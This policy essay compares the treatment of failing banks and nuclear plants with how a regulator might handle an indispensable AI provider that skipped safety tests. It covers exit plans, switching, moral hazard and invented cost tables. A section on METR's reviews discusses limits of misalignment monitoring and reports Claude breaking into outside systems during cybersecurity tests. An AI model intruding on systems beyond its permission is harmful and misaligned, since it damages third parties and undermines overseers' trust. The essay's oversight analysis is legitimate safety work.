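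The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 programmers and has a less dramatic result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first paper's 50% figure is a poor guide to the harm a withdrawal does. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and the programmers could still do their jobs without it.

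Outages test this over shorter periods. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors evidently didn't switch to another chatbot during those few hours, though nothing stopped them. The drop in trading is better evidence of reliance than of harm, because fewer trades don't necessarily leave anyone worse off.

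How long outages last can matter more than how often they happen. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT's failures were rarer than Claude's but took longer to fix (*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*). A bank that can tolerate an hour's interruption might prefer ten five-minute failures to one that lasts an afternoon.

Surveys of corporate buyers suggest that many use several models but few change supplier. In Andreessen Horowitz's *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, 37% of companies used at least five models. In Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, only 11% had switched provider in the past year. Both firms invest in AI developers, and the surveys are more than a year old, so the figures are only a rough guide. Companies tend to pick different models for different jobs, so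 a company that uses five may still have no substitute for any of them.

None of these studies covers a hospital or benefits office that lost a model it had used for months and could no longer work without. The claims that such a withdrawal would be disastrous and that users would cope are both predictions.

### How much quality a customer would lose

A customer who switches providers probably loses little quality on general work. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on its capabilities index.

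If the closed models were all unavailable, a customer could download an open-weight one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A public office that could not use a Chinese model could use Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind. At worst, then, the customer would go back to roughly what the best models could do in June 2026.

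The limit applies to average scores over many tests, and the gap on one kind of task can be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at more than half a year. A general score also doesn't show how well a model sorts chest scans. If Calder has tuned its model on the hospitals' own images, the nearest substitute may be much worse until someone tunes it too.

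An open-weight model is useful as a fallback because no order to a provider can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. For the same reason, a regulator can't easily recall that copy if it turns out to be dangerous. The hospital also has to find the computers and staff to run it.

Most of the work of switching is testing whether the new model is good enough. Shelby points out that a model may give different answers to identical inputs, which makes testing harder. To compare the old and new models, a hospital has to put enough scans through both, and run each one more than once, to tell a real difference from random variation. If it tests too little, the new model may rank urgent cases too low without anyone noticing.

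### Why customers rarely keep a spare

A hospital could do most of this testing in advance and keep a spare model ready. Suppose that costs €50,000 a year. Without a spare, losing Calder would cost the hospital €600,000 in temporary radiologists, and delays would do its patients harm valued at another €900,000. If the chance of losing Calder in a given year is 5%, the spare saves the hospital an average of €30,000 a year, so a manager who looks only at the budget will not buy it. Including the harm to patients raises the average saving to €75,000 a year, which is more than the spare costs.

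If hospital managers expect the regulator to spare Calder, they will put the chance of losing it at 1% or 2% and prepare even less. The regulator then finds that the hospitals can't leave Calder, and has a better reason to spare it.

### Rules that require an exit plan

Financial regulators have dealt with this by requiring firms to prepare whether or not it pays. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other technology. A bank must identify alternatives for each important function that relies on an outside supplier, and must write, test and review an exit plan. Its contract must oblige the supplier to keep the service going for a transition period. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the supplier commits a significant breach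 of the law, as Calder arguably has.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers customers of cloud services in any industry. A provider can demand at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If it can show that meeting this deadline is technically impossible, it may take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers will not be allowed to charge for switching. The Act was written with storage and computing in mind, and it is less certain how far it covers a model sold through an online interface.

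Britain places duties on the suppliers themselves. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. According to Shelby, the joint rules issued by the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators date from November 2024. A designated company must plan, among other things, for an orderly transfer of its services if they end.

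All three sets of rules would make Calder easier to replace, but a sudden recall would defeat part of their purpose. DORA's transition period helps a bank only while the supplier can legally keep serving it. In June 2026, a clause promising six months of continued service would not have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running. If an AI regulator wants banks to benefit from their exit plans, it has to include a transition period in its own order. It could start by asking for the plans, which should show how long each bank needs.

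Under DORA, a national supervisor can also, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks identified. The supervisor could set different dates for different banks, and hospitals could keep using the service. But this power covers only suppliers that the European authorities have designated as critical.

### Which AI companies the rules reach

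The first European list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. In July 2026, Shelby could report only that commentators expected the British Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

Designating a cloud company covers some of the risk, because many banks use AI models through a cloud company. But the European authorities' powers over Amazon's cloud would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic had to disable the model itself.

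The designation regimes are also about finance. Hospitals and benefits offices have no equivalent of DORA's detailed exit plans, though they would find Calder hardest to replace. The banks have the strictest rules and the best fallback of Calder's essential customers.

Even good exit plans can fail if everyone uses them at once. Suppose Calder serves 40 hospitals, and all of their plans name the same rival. Each hospital needs three months to move, and the rival has enough engineers to help ten at a time, so the last hospitals would finish moving after a year. Every plan would have passed its test, because each hospital tested its plan alone. Shelby makes a similar point about firms that build on the same few models and share a dependency that none of them can see individually. Only an authority that collects the plans can add up the demand on the rival and tell some hospitals to choose another.

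### Preparing before the old methods disappear

Proposals in the United States would extend this kind of planning beyond finance. ARI (2026) argues for treating AI infrastructure as its own critical infrastructure sector, a status that brings government and companies together to plan for disruptions. Its criteria include whether a disruption would seriously damage security, the economy or public health, and whether existing rules already manage the risks across the sector. The status would help a regulator find out who depends on whom, but it would not require any hospital to have a second model.

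In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out an agenda for AI in power, water, transport and communications infrastructure. They want governments and companies to apply established methods for making new technology resilient, and to do so now, while changing course is still affordable. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The consequences of failure vary by industry. A faulty model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a water company could cut off the water supply.

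Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. This is the strongest reason to hurry, because a replacement model takes months to approve but an experienced workforce can take years to rebuild. The military analysts who lost Claude could still read the reports themselves, but Calder's benefits offices have already let their caseworkers go. A second model would not help the offices if it shared the first one's flaw. They could rehire a few caseworkers now and have them decide one day's claims each month without the model. This would also show how many more people the offices would need if the model became unavailable.

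## Does the comparison with failing banks hold for a safety failure?

Much of the evidence behind all four answers comes from banking, so its value for AI depends on how closely an unsafe model resembles an insolvent bank. A weak bank may recover without anyone fixing it if interest rates fall while it waits. A flaw in Calder's model will not correct itself that way, and attackers may get better at exploiting it.

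### Who loses, and whether anyone can repay them

A failing bank loses money, and the law sets in advance who bears the losses. The owners lose first, then the unsecured creditors, while the deposit insurer covers insured customers. A supervisor who leaves the bank open also knows roughly the most this could cost the insurer, because the bank's books show how much it owes depositors.

The owners bear the first loss when a bank fails, but the order is closer to the reverse when a model helps an attacker. Suppose Calder is worth €200 million and an attack carried out with its model does €2 billion of damage to hospitals and their patients. Even if every victim sues and wins, they can recover only €200 million between them. They may well recover nothing, because they would have to prove what the model contributed, and the loss would then fall on them before it reached Calder's owners.

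Calder is therefore more like a bank with too little capital than its profits suggest. A bank supervisor would compare the owners' stake with the losses they might cause and tell them to put in more. An AI regulator could similarly require insurance against damage to third parties, on top of any bond that pays for a wind-down. But the insurer would need some idea of how large the damage could be.

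Money can also repair less of the harm from a safety failure than from a bank failure. The authorities could protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits over a weekend, but nobody can make a patient's medical records private again after they are published. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* treats potential irreversibility as one of four features of systemic risk, along with scale, harm to whole groups or institutions, and unpredictable spread. Bank failures can do lasting harm too. The American states that Hundtofte studied had deeper slumps after more forbearance, and deposit insurance did not help people who lost their jobs. The difference is greatest when a model could help to kill people, because a regulator that lets it run risks a loss that no fund can cover.

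### How trouble spreads

A sound bank can fail because people fear that it will. If enough depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its assets cheaply, which can make it insolvent. A government guarantee may stop this at no cost, since depositors who believe it have no reason to withdraw. An AI model's safety does not depend on public confidence, so a government announcement cannot restore it. An AI regulator therefore lacks one of the best reasons that bank authorities have for a rescue.

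AI failures spread differently from bank failures. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes how a single widely used model can carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation. Separate models can also fail together if their developers used similar data or designs. A hospital that leaves Calder may therefore find the same flaw in a rival's model, whereas depositors leaving an insolvent bank can usually find a solvent one.

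Closing Calder could also spread trouble if dozens of hospitals turned to one competitor that could not serve them all. Bank authorities know this problem well, and their work on substitutes and transfer plans applies to AI with little change.

### What money can cure

The bank in the earlier example owes its depositors 95 and has loans worth 93. If the government puts in 7, the bank has assets of 100 and its capital is back to 5. The loans are no better than they were, but the bank can repay all its depositors.

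A gift of €20 million to Calder would not work like this. It could pay for the missing tests and perhaps for better engineers, but if nobody knows how to block the bypass, the model will remain just as dangerous. Calder might also spend the money on finding new customers. Money fixes a safety failure only where lack of money caused it, as may be partly true of Thames Water's pipes, and Calder was profitable when it skipped its tests.

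Public money would do more good going to the hospitals than to the provider. It could pay for extra radiologists or for validating a second model, which would reduce the harm of withdrawing the first. This is like protecting a failed bank's depositors while letting its owners lose their stake, so this part of the comparison holds if the support goes to the users.

### METR's review of a risk report

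Supervisors often measured bank capital badly, but they had a number to argue about. The nearest thing for an AI model is a long argument in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on claims such as that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected as "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.)

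*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic moved its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Nobody can say how large that change is, whereas anyone can calculate how much a bank has lost when its capital falls from 10% to 8%.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had taken on the work before Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators and did not have the level of access it described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the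 reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

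If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great damage, its safety is weak evidence that the next version will be safe. A regulator that accepted the low July rating would have to assess each new release from scratch.

The doubt about detection is more awkward. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test passes every safe model but also eight in ten of the dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 8%. If the test passed only one dangerous model in ten, a pass would lower the chance to about 1%. The provider would hold the same certificate either way. A regulator could not tell how much the certificate lowered the risk without knowing how often the test missed dangerous models.

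Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that to be more confident, it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

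Companies can also overlook harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and discovered it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the result came about seven months after the fourth incident, and the company might have taken longer if no outsider had been due to receive the records.

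### What this means for a fixed trigger

Prompt corrective action can attach a duty to a capital ratio because a 2% ratio means much the same at one bank as at another. A threshold for danger would be harder to use, as a second METR review illustrates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI models could automate research, including research on AI itself. The evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

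If a law had required withdrawal at that threshold, it might have cut customers off from models that both METR and Anthropic considered low-risk. A law that relied on the "low" rating for misalignment would not have required any action, even though METR had doubts about the methods behind that rating.

More data would not necessarily have settled the disagreement. In its separate assessment of research at Anthropic, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A provider facing withdrawal would argue each of those interpretations in court.

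The company can also change the threshold, so the threshold does not bind it. The August report from Anthropic lists changes to two of Anthropic's thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. These changes may well have been improvements, but thrift regulators also had reasons for changing their capital rules.

AI also has no equivalent of the independent auditor who signs a bank's accounts. Gyges argues that METR's social ties to Anthropic would probably require it to withdraw from judging the company if it were held to the legal standard for accountants. Even so, METR (2026) wrote in a review published in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

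None of this weakens the triggers in the illustrative ladder, which depend on the provider's conduct. A danger threshold could still start an investigation with a deadline, instead of a withdrawal. The law could also set a minimum standard for the tests. Independent engineers would train copies of the model to misbehave in known ways and count how many the provider's tests caught. If the tests caught fewer than nine in ten, the regulator would treat the model as untested. Anthropic already cites its experience with deliberately flawed training as part of its case. But tests that catch planted faults may miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

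### The Davis-Besse reactor

In some ways, Calder is more like a nuclear plant than a bank. A plant can be profitable and useful while posing a danger that only an inspection will reveal. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to shut down FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

Operators of other reactors had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked tube could break away and let cooling water escape. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

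After the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid, which was worse than cracks. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining held, although nobody had designed it to withstand the reactor's pressure.

The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency also seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the report.

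In 2004 the GAO, in a separate investigation, criticised the decision on other grounds. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but had not understood their importance or fully reported them. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It had no guidance for deciding when a plant should shut, so it used its guidance on changes to operating licences, but did not always follow it. It underestimated the risk, and even its estimate was above the level it generally accepted.

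FirstEnergy also gave its regulator unreliable information. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Safety regulators, like bank supervisors, can evidently be lenient towards a company that people depend on. The NRC had the power to act and had drafted an order, but it still gave way. It did so even though FirstEnergy could buy electricity elsewhere while the plant was closed, whereas Calder's hospitals could not get scan-sorting elsewhere at a few days' notice. The banking evidence on how regulators behave therefore seems to apply better to safety failures than the banking evidence on what their delays cost.

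The NRC and FirstEnergy had also been arguing about the wrong danger, the chance that a cracked tube would break. Neither side's calculations included a hole in the lid. Calder's regulator could make the same mistake if it negotiates over the bypass it knows about and misses a worse problem that the half of the tests Calder skipped would have revealed.

The hole in the reactor's lid had been growing for years, so the extra seven weeks probably did little to enlarge it, but the reactor ran throughout that time with a lid that might have given way. Davis-Besse is also a single case, and it is famous because it nearly ended in an accident. Regulators may have granted other plants similar extensions that did no harm and were never written up.

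### Comparing the costs of the four answers

Invented figures can show how dangerous a model would have to be before leniency became a mistake. Let *h* be the expected harm from one month of normal operation of Calder's model, on a scale where the disruption from an abrupt shutdown is 100. The abrupt shutdown represents the harshest form of automatic enforcement. Calder needs 24 months to repair the model, and restrictions and a wind-down each halve the monthly harm while they last.

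| Answer | Disruption | Harm before exit or repair | Total cost | Cheapest when *h* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 0 | 24 months at *h* | 24*h* | Below 0.42 |
| Restricted operation | 5 | 24 months at half of *h* | 5 + 12*h* | 0.42 to 1.67 |
| Six-month wind-down | 20 | 6 months at half of *h* | 20 + 3*h* | 1.67 to 26.7 |
| Abrupt shutdown | 100 | None | 100 | Above 26.7 |

Each boundary is the point at which two options lead to the same total loss. For leniency and restrictions, this happens when 24*h* = 5 + 12*h*, so *h* = 5/12, or about 0.42. The comparison assumes that the harm stops at exit or repair, and that the regulator's choice does not change how careful other providers are.

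The wind-down gives the smallest loss over the widest range of *h*, but this depends on setting the loss from an abrupt shutdown at 100. If that loss were only 40, an abrupt shutdown would be the best option for any *h* above 6.7. Nobody has measured what happens when a hospital loses a model it has used for months, so the loss from disruption may be as uncertain as the danger.

Repair time matters most to the two answers that wait for it. If the other figures stay the same, the boundaries move as follows.

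| Months until repair | Leniency is cheapest | Restrictions are cheapest | Wind-down is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Below 1.67 | 1.67 to 31.7 | Never |
| 12 | Below 0.83 | 0.83 to 5 | 5 to 26.7 |
| 24 | Below 0.42 | 0.42 to 1.67 | 1.67 to 26.7 |
| 48 | Below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 26.7 |

If Calder can repair the model within six months, the hospitals have no reason to move. If the repair takes 48 months, restrictions make sense only when the danger is mild. If the cost of keeping them in place also doubled, the range of danger for which they make sense would shrink further, to between 0.42 and 0.48.

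A regulator can make a reasonable decision at each step and still end up with a higher total cost than a wind-down. Suppose *h* is 3 and Calder promises to finish within a year. The regulator chooses restrictions because they would cost 5 + 18 = 23, against 29 for a wind-down. A year later Calder asks for another year. The initial 5 is already spent, so waiting costs 18, while a wind-down still costs 29. If the regulator keeps agreeing and Calder finishes after four years, the total is 77. Thrift regulators similarly lost more money through renewals than through the first delay. A regulator can guard against this by judging each request by how long earlier repairs took instead of by the provider's latest promise.

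The ranking also changes if the substitutes are unsafe. Suppose the hospitals move to a rival whose model does the same monthly harm until the whole industry repairs the flaw in month 24. A wind-down then costs 20 + 3*h* + 18*h*, because the harm continues for 18 months after the last user leaves Calder. Restrictions still cost 5 + 12*h*, which is less than a wind-down however large *h* is. A shutdown does no better if users reconnect to a rival after six months.

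If the rival does a quarter of the harm, a wind-down becomes better than restrictions once *h* passes 3.33, twice the original boundary. If the rival does half the harm or more, a wind-down is never better. So when the regulator tests the likely substitutes, it does not have to find a perfect one.

These figures assume that the harm arises from the hospitals' use of AI. If attackers cause it and can open accounts with a rival, even restrictions on Calder achieve nothing, and leniency is the least harmful way to treat Calder alone. The regulator would have to act against every provider with the flaw, and the disruption would exceed 100 if it shut them all down, since nobody would have a substitute.

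So far we have assumed that the regulator knows *h*. METR's reviews suggest that it probably wouldn't know *h* even to within a factor of ten. Suppose its best guess is 1, but 0.1 and 10 are just as likely.

| Answer | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 2.4 | 24 | 240 | 88.8 |
| Restricted operation | 6.2 | 17 | 125 | 49.4 |
| Six-month wind-down | 20.3 | 23 | 50 | 31.1 |
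| Abrupt shutdown | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The wind-down has the lowest average cost, although a regulator who relied on the best guess would choose restrictions. A needless wind-down wastes about 18 units if the model is nearly harmless, while leniency wastes 190 if it is very dangerous. Uncertainty therefore favours the more cautious option when the harm is as likely to be several times larger than the best guess as several times smaller.

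It also makes testing valuable. If the regulator could learn the true *h* before choosing, its loss would be 2.4, 17 or 50, an average of 23.1. That is 8 units less than the average loss from the best choice made without knowing *h*, so a quick, reliable test would be worth running if it added less than 8 units of loss. In Calder's case, the regulator could impose restrictions on the first day and run the missing tests while the restrictions were in force.

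The arithmetic is least reliable when a failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the model does little everyday harm, with *h* at 0.1, but each month carries a small chance of a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm. A chance of 1 in 100,000 adds 1 to *h* and makes restrictions the option with the smallest expected loss. At 1 in 10,000 the best option becomes a wind-down, and at 1 in 1,000 an immediate shutdown. Tests that cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities are unlikely to distinguish between these chances.

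The restrictions might not halve this kind of harm, either, if the danger is that the model acts on its own. If they don't reduce the harm at all, they are always worse than leniency in this example. A wind-down has a total loss of 20 + 6*h*, which is the lowest of the options when *h* is between about 1.1 and 13.3. Above that range, an abrupt shutdown has the lowest total loss.

A deposit insurer can spread its losses over hundreds of banks and collect premiums in good years to pay for bad ones. A society cannot do this with a disaster it would not recover from, so multiplying a small chance by a large loss may understate the case for caution. A legislature could instead set a maximum acceptable monthly chance of such a disaster, whatever the benefits of the service. But it would have to specify how much evidence is needed before a risk counts. Otherwise a regulator could justify closing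 any provider by imagining a large enough disaster, and a provider could avoid closure by never running the tests that would reveal the risk.

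## Does the prospect of leniency make providers less safe?

The cost comparison for Calder assumed that the regulator's choice would not change how careful providers are. If providers skimp on safety because they expect leniency, each reprieve costs more than estimated, and much of the extra cost may fall on people who have never used Calder's model.

### How a threat of closure loses its force

Economists would expect time inconsistency to weaken safety in four steps:

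1. The regulator threatens to withdraw any model whose provider breaks a safety obligation.
2. Hospitals and public offices build their work around one provider's model.
3. Withdrawing that model now costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the regulator would rather leave it alone.
4. The provider foresees this and spends less on safety, or more on making itself hard to replace.

Suppose Calder is deciding whether to spend €4 million on full tests of its next version. With the tests, there is a 5% chance that the version has a serious flaw and the regulator discovers it. Without them, the chance is 30%. A withdrawal would cost Calder €40 million. (All these figures are invented.)

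| What Calder expects if the regulator finds a flaw | Average cost with tests (€ million) | Average cost without tests (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain withdrawal | 4 + 2 = 6 | 12 |
| A one-in-five chance of withdrawal | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Certain leniency | 4 | 0 |

Calder saves money by skipping the tests whenever it puts the chance of withdrawal below 40%.

The regulator decides whether to withdraw the model only after finding a flaw, but Calder can predict that decision in advance. Leaving the flawed model in service until Calder repairs it would cause €30 million of expected harm to the public. While Calder has few customers, withdrawing the model would cause only €10 million of disruption, so the regulator withdraws it. Once the hospitals depend on the model, withdrawal would cause €80 million of disruption, so the regulator leaves it in service.

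The regulator has chosen the cheaper option, but people are worse off than if it had had no choice. An untested version costs the public €9 million on average (30% of €30 million). If the law forced the regulator to withdraw a flawed model whatever the disruption, Calder would run the tests. The average cost would then be €8 million, made up of €4 million for the tests and €4 million for disruption (5% of €80 million). Calder would also lose an average of €2 million in business. If rivals gained more than half of that business, the threat would be worth making, even though the regulator would, on rare occasions, have to carry it out. On each of those occasions, though, the regulator could save €50 million by relenting.

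The agency might carry out the threat anyway, to convince other providers that its threats are credible. But each later decision like Calder's that this influenced would save at most €1 million, so it would have to influence more than 50 of them to make up for the extra disruption. An agency that supervises thousands of banks might influence that many, but one that supervises a handful of large AI companies probably would not.

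Calder might also pay to become indispensable. Suppose a withdrawal would cause only €20 million of disruption, so the regulator would order it. Calder's best choice is then to test, at an average cost of €6 million. For €1 million, Calder could instead connect its model to the hospitals' records and scheduling systems free of charge. If that raised the disruption to €80 million, Calder could skip the tests and be €5 million better off, even if the connections earned it nothing.

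A fine avoids most of this difficulty because the hospitals keep their service while Calder pays. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a discovered flaw by 25 percentage points, so the tests would be worth running if discovery always led to a fine of more than €16 million. But the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 million is €15 million. If inspectors found only half as many flaws, the fine would have to exceed €32 million, which might bankrupt the company and interrupt the service.

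The regulator can also restore the threat by making it cheaper to carry out. If a rehearsed wind-down cut the total cost of ending the service to €25 million, the regulator would again have a reason to act, so Calder would again have a reason to test. Rules that help customers switch providers have the same effect.

### Why banks gain by failing together

Even small banks can expect leniency. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, point out that healthy banks can buy failed ones when only a few fail, but when many fail at once, the regulator's best option is to bail some or all of them out. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, and that incentive is stronger for small banks.

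The Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail* illustrates the incentive with banks that can lend to homebuyers only in Florida or New York, where one state will turn out to have a high default rate. In the simplest case, there are two banks and each picks one state. If they pick different states, one bank is sure to fail and the other buys it, so each bank's owners have an even chance of losing everything. If both pick Florida, they survive or fail together, and the government rescues both if they fail. The owners are then safer, but the public faces an even chance of a crisis.

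AI providers could gain similar protection by sharing their rivals' weaknesses. If one bypass defeats every model on the market, a regulator can hardly withdraw them all, so a provider that pays for a better safeguard gets little regulatory benefit from it. OpenAI has defended itself against California by saying that every major laboratory has the same problem. A shared weakness doesn't prove that any laboratory chose it, since developers also copy each other to save money and because the methods often work.

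There is good evidence that bank regulators hold back when many banks are weak. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions bought another 32. Some of the purchased banks might otherwise have failed, so Brown and Dinç modelled a purchase as a separate way for a bank to leave the sample.

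Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to act against a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak. When the health of the other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate at which governments closed or took over banks increased by between about 15% and 40%. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for financial crises, the state of the economy and bank size. It was stronger for large banks and for governments with large budget deficits, which suggests that officials were partly trying to avoid the expense of intervening.

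These results show that regulators delayed, but not that banks took more risk because they expected the delay. The bank failures also differ from Calder's case because in 34 of the 40, the government took the bank over and kept it running, which the EU's AI Office has no power to do with a provider. A regulator with that power can remove the owners without cutting off the customers, so its threat against the owners stays believable even when the bank is indispensable.

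Economists have suggested ways to make failing together less attractive. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, propose helping surviving banks buy the failed ones, which rewards a bank for surviving when others don't. A government could similarly pay a safer rival to take on Calder's hospitals. Wagner and Zeng (2024), in *Too-many-to-fail and the design of bailout regimes*, show that if a regulator names in advance which banks it would help first, banks lose the incentive to copy each other's investments. An AI regulator might likewise announce that, if several models share a flaw, it will first withdraw the one whose developer tested least.

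### What lenders expected from governments

Bond prices can be used to measure expectations of rescue, because lenders charge a bank less interest if they think the government will repay them should it fail. Independent Women's *The Too Big to Fail Advantage* (2014) reports International Monetary Fund estimates of how much less the most important banks were paying in 2013. The last column applies those estimates to a hypothetical bank with debts of 100 billion in its own currency.

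| Where the bank is based | Discount on its interest rate (percentage points) | Saving each year on debts of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least about 0.15 | At least about 150 million |
| United Kingdom | 0.20 to 0.60 | 200 to 600 million |
| Japan | 0.25 to 0.60 | 250 to 600 million |
| Euro area | 0.60 to 0.90 | 600 to 900 million |

The American discount was significantly larger in 2009. After the crisis, governments required big banks to hold more capital and prepared to make creditors bear losses, and lenders seem to have believed them. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimate that the chance of a bailout implied by market prices fell significantly for the largest American banks. The cost of those banks' wholesale borrowing, for a given risk of insolvency, rose about 170%.

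Other assessments are more guarded. The Financial Stability Board (2021) reported that its indicators of moral hazard had moved in the right direction. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's blog, discusses the Board's finding that the borrowing advantage had shrunk but not disappeared. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a critique of the Board's draft, says in its subtitle that the problem "is still with us". Darrell Duffie writes in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that the prospect of a bailout no longer encourages the largest banks to grow quickly, but governments have yet to show they will impose the losses when a bank fails. Switzerland's decision not to use its plan for Credit Suisse in 2023 suggests that his doubt about governments was justified.

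This history is moderately encouraging for AI, because governments weakened the expectation of rescue by changing what would happen in a failure. But these studies measure what lenders believed about public money, and no traded security has a price that depends on whether a regulator would enforce a testing rule against Calder.

### OpenAI's backstop and the campaign against bailouts

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "federal backstop". Sam Altman backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no bailout. Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from a rescue, because investors and business partners feel safer and politicians hesitate to end policies that help the company build and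 power data centres.

Leicht also thinks the remark backfired, because the impression was most effective while nobody stated it openly. He doubts that a rescue was ever likely, since OpenAI employs few people, other companies could reuse its computing power, and AI is unpopular with voters. But he infers the company's motives from its incentives, and he does not discuss safety testing.

In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" He worried that a chain of contracts between data centres, energy suppliers and communities held too much debt, according to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). John Williams of the New York Fed was less concerned, because the companies borrowing had high earnings.

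Several politicians and researchers want to rule out a rescue in advance. Schiff (2026), the senator behind the MONITOR Act, said while promoting his November Wall Street Journal article, *No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail*, that Congress must make clear "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". He planned a Senate resolution saying so, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). A House resolution from Casar (2026) opposes both rescue money and "exceptional regulatory support" for companies pushed towards insolvency by turmoil in the AI market. Sherer, in the Open Markets Institute report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist requests for help. Ramzanali (2026), in the Vanderbilt University paper *After the AI Crash*, also opposes bailouts, but says that any relief the government grants should bring public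 benefits such as shares in the companies.

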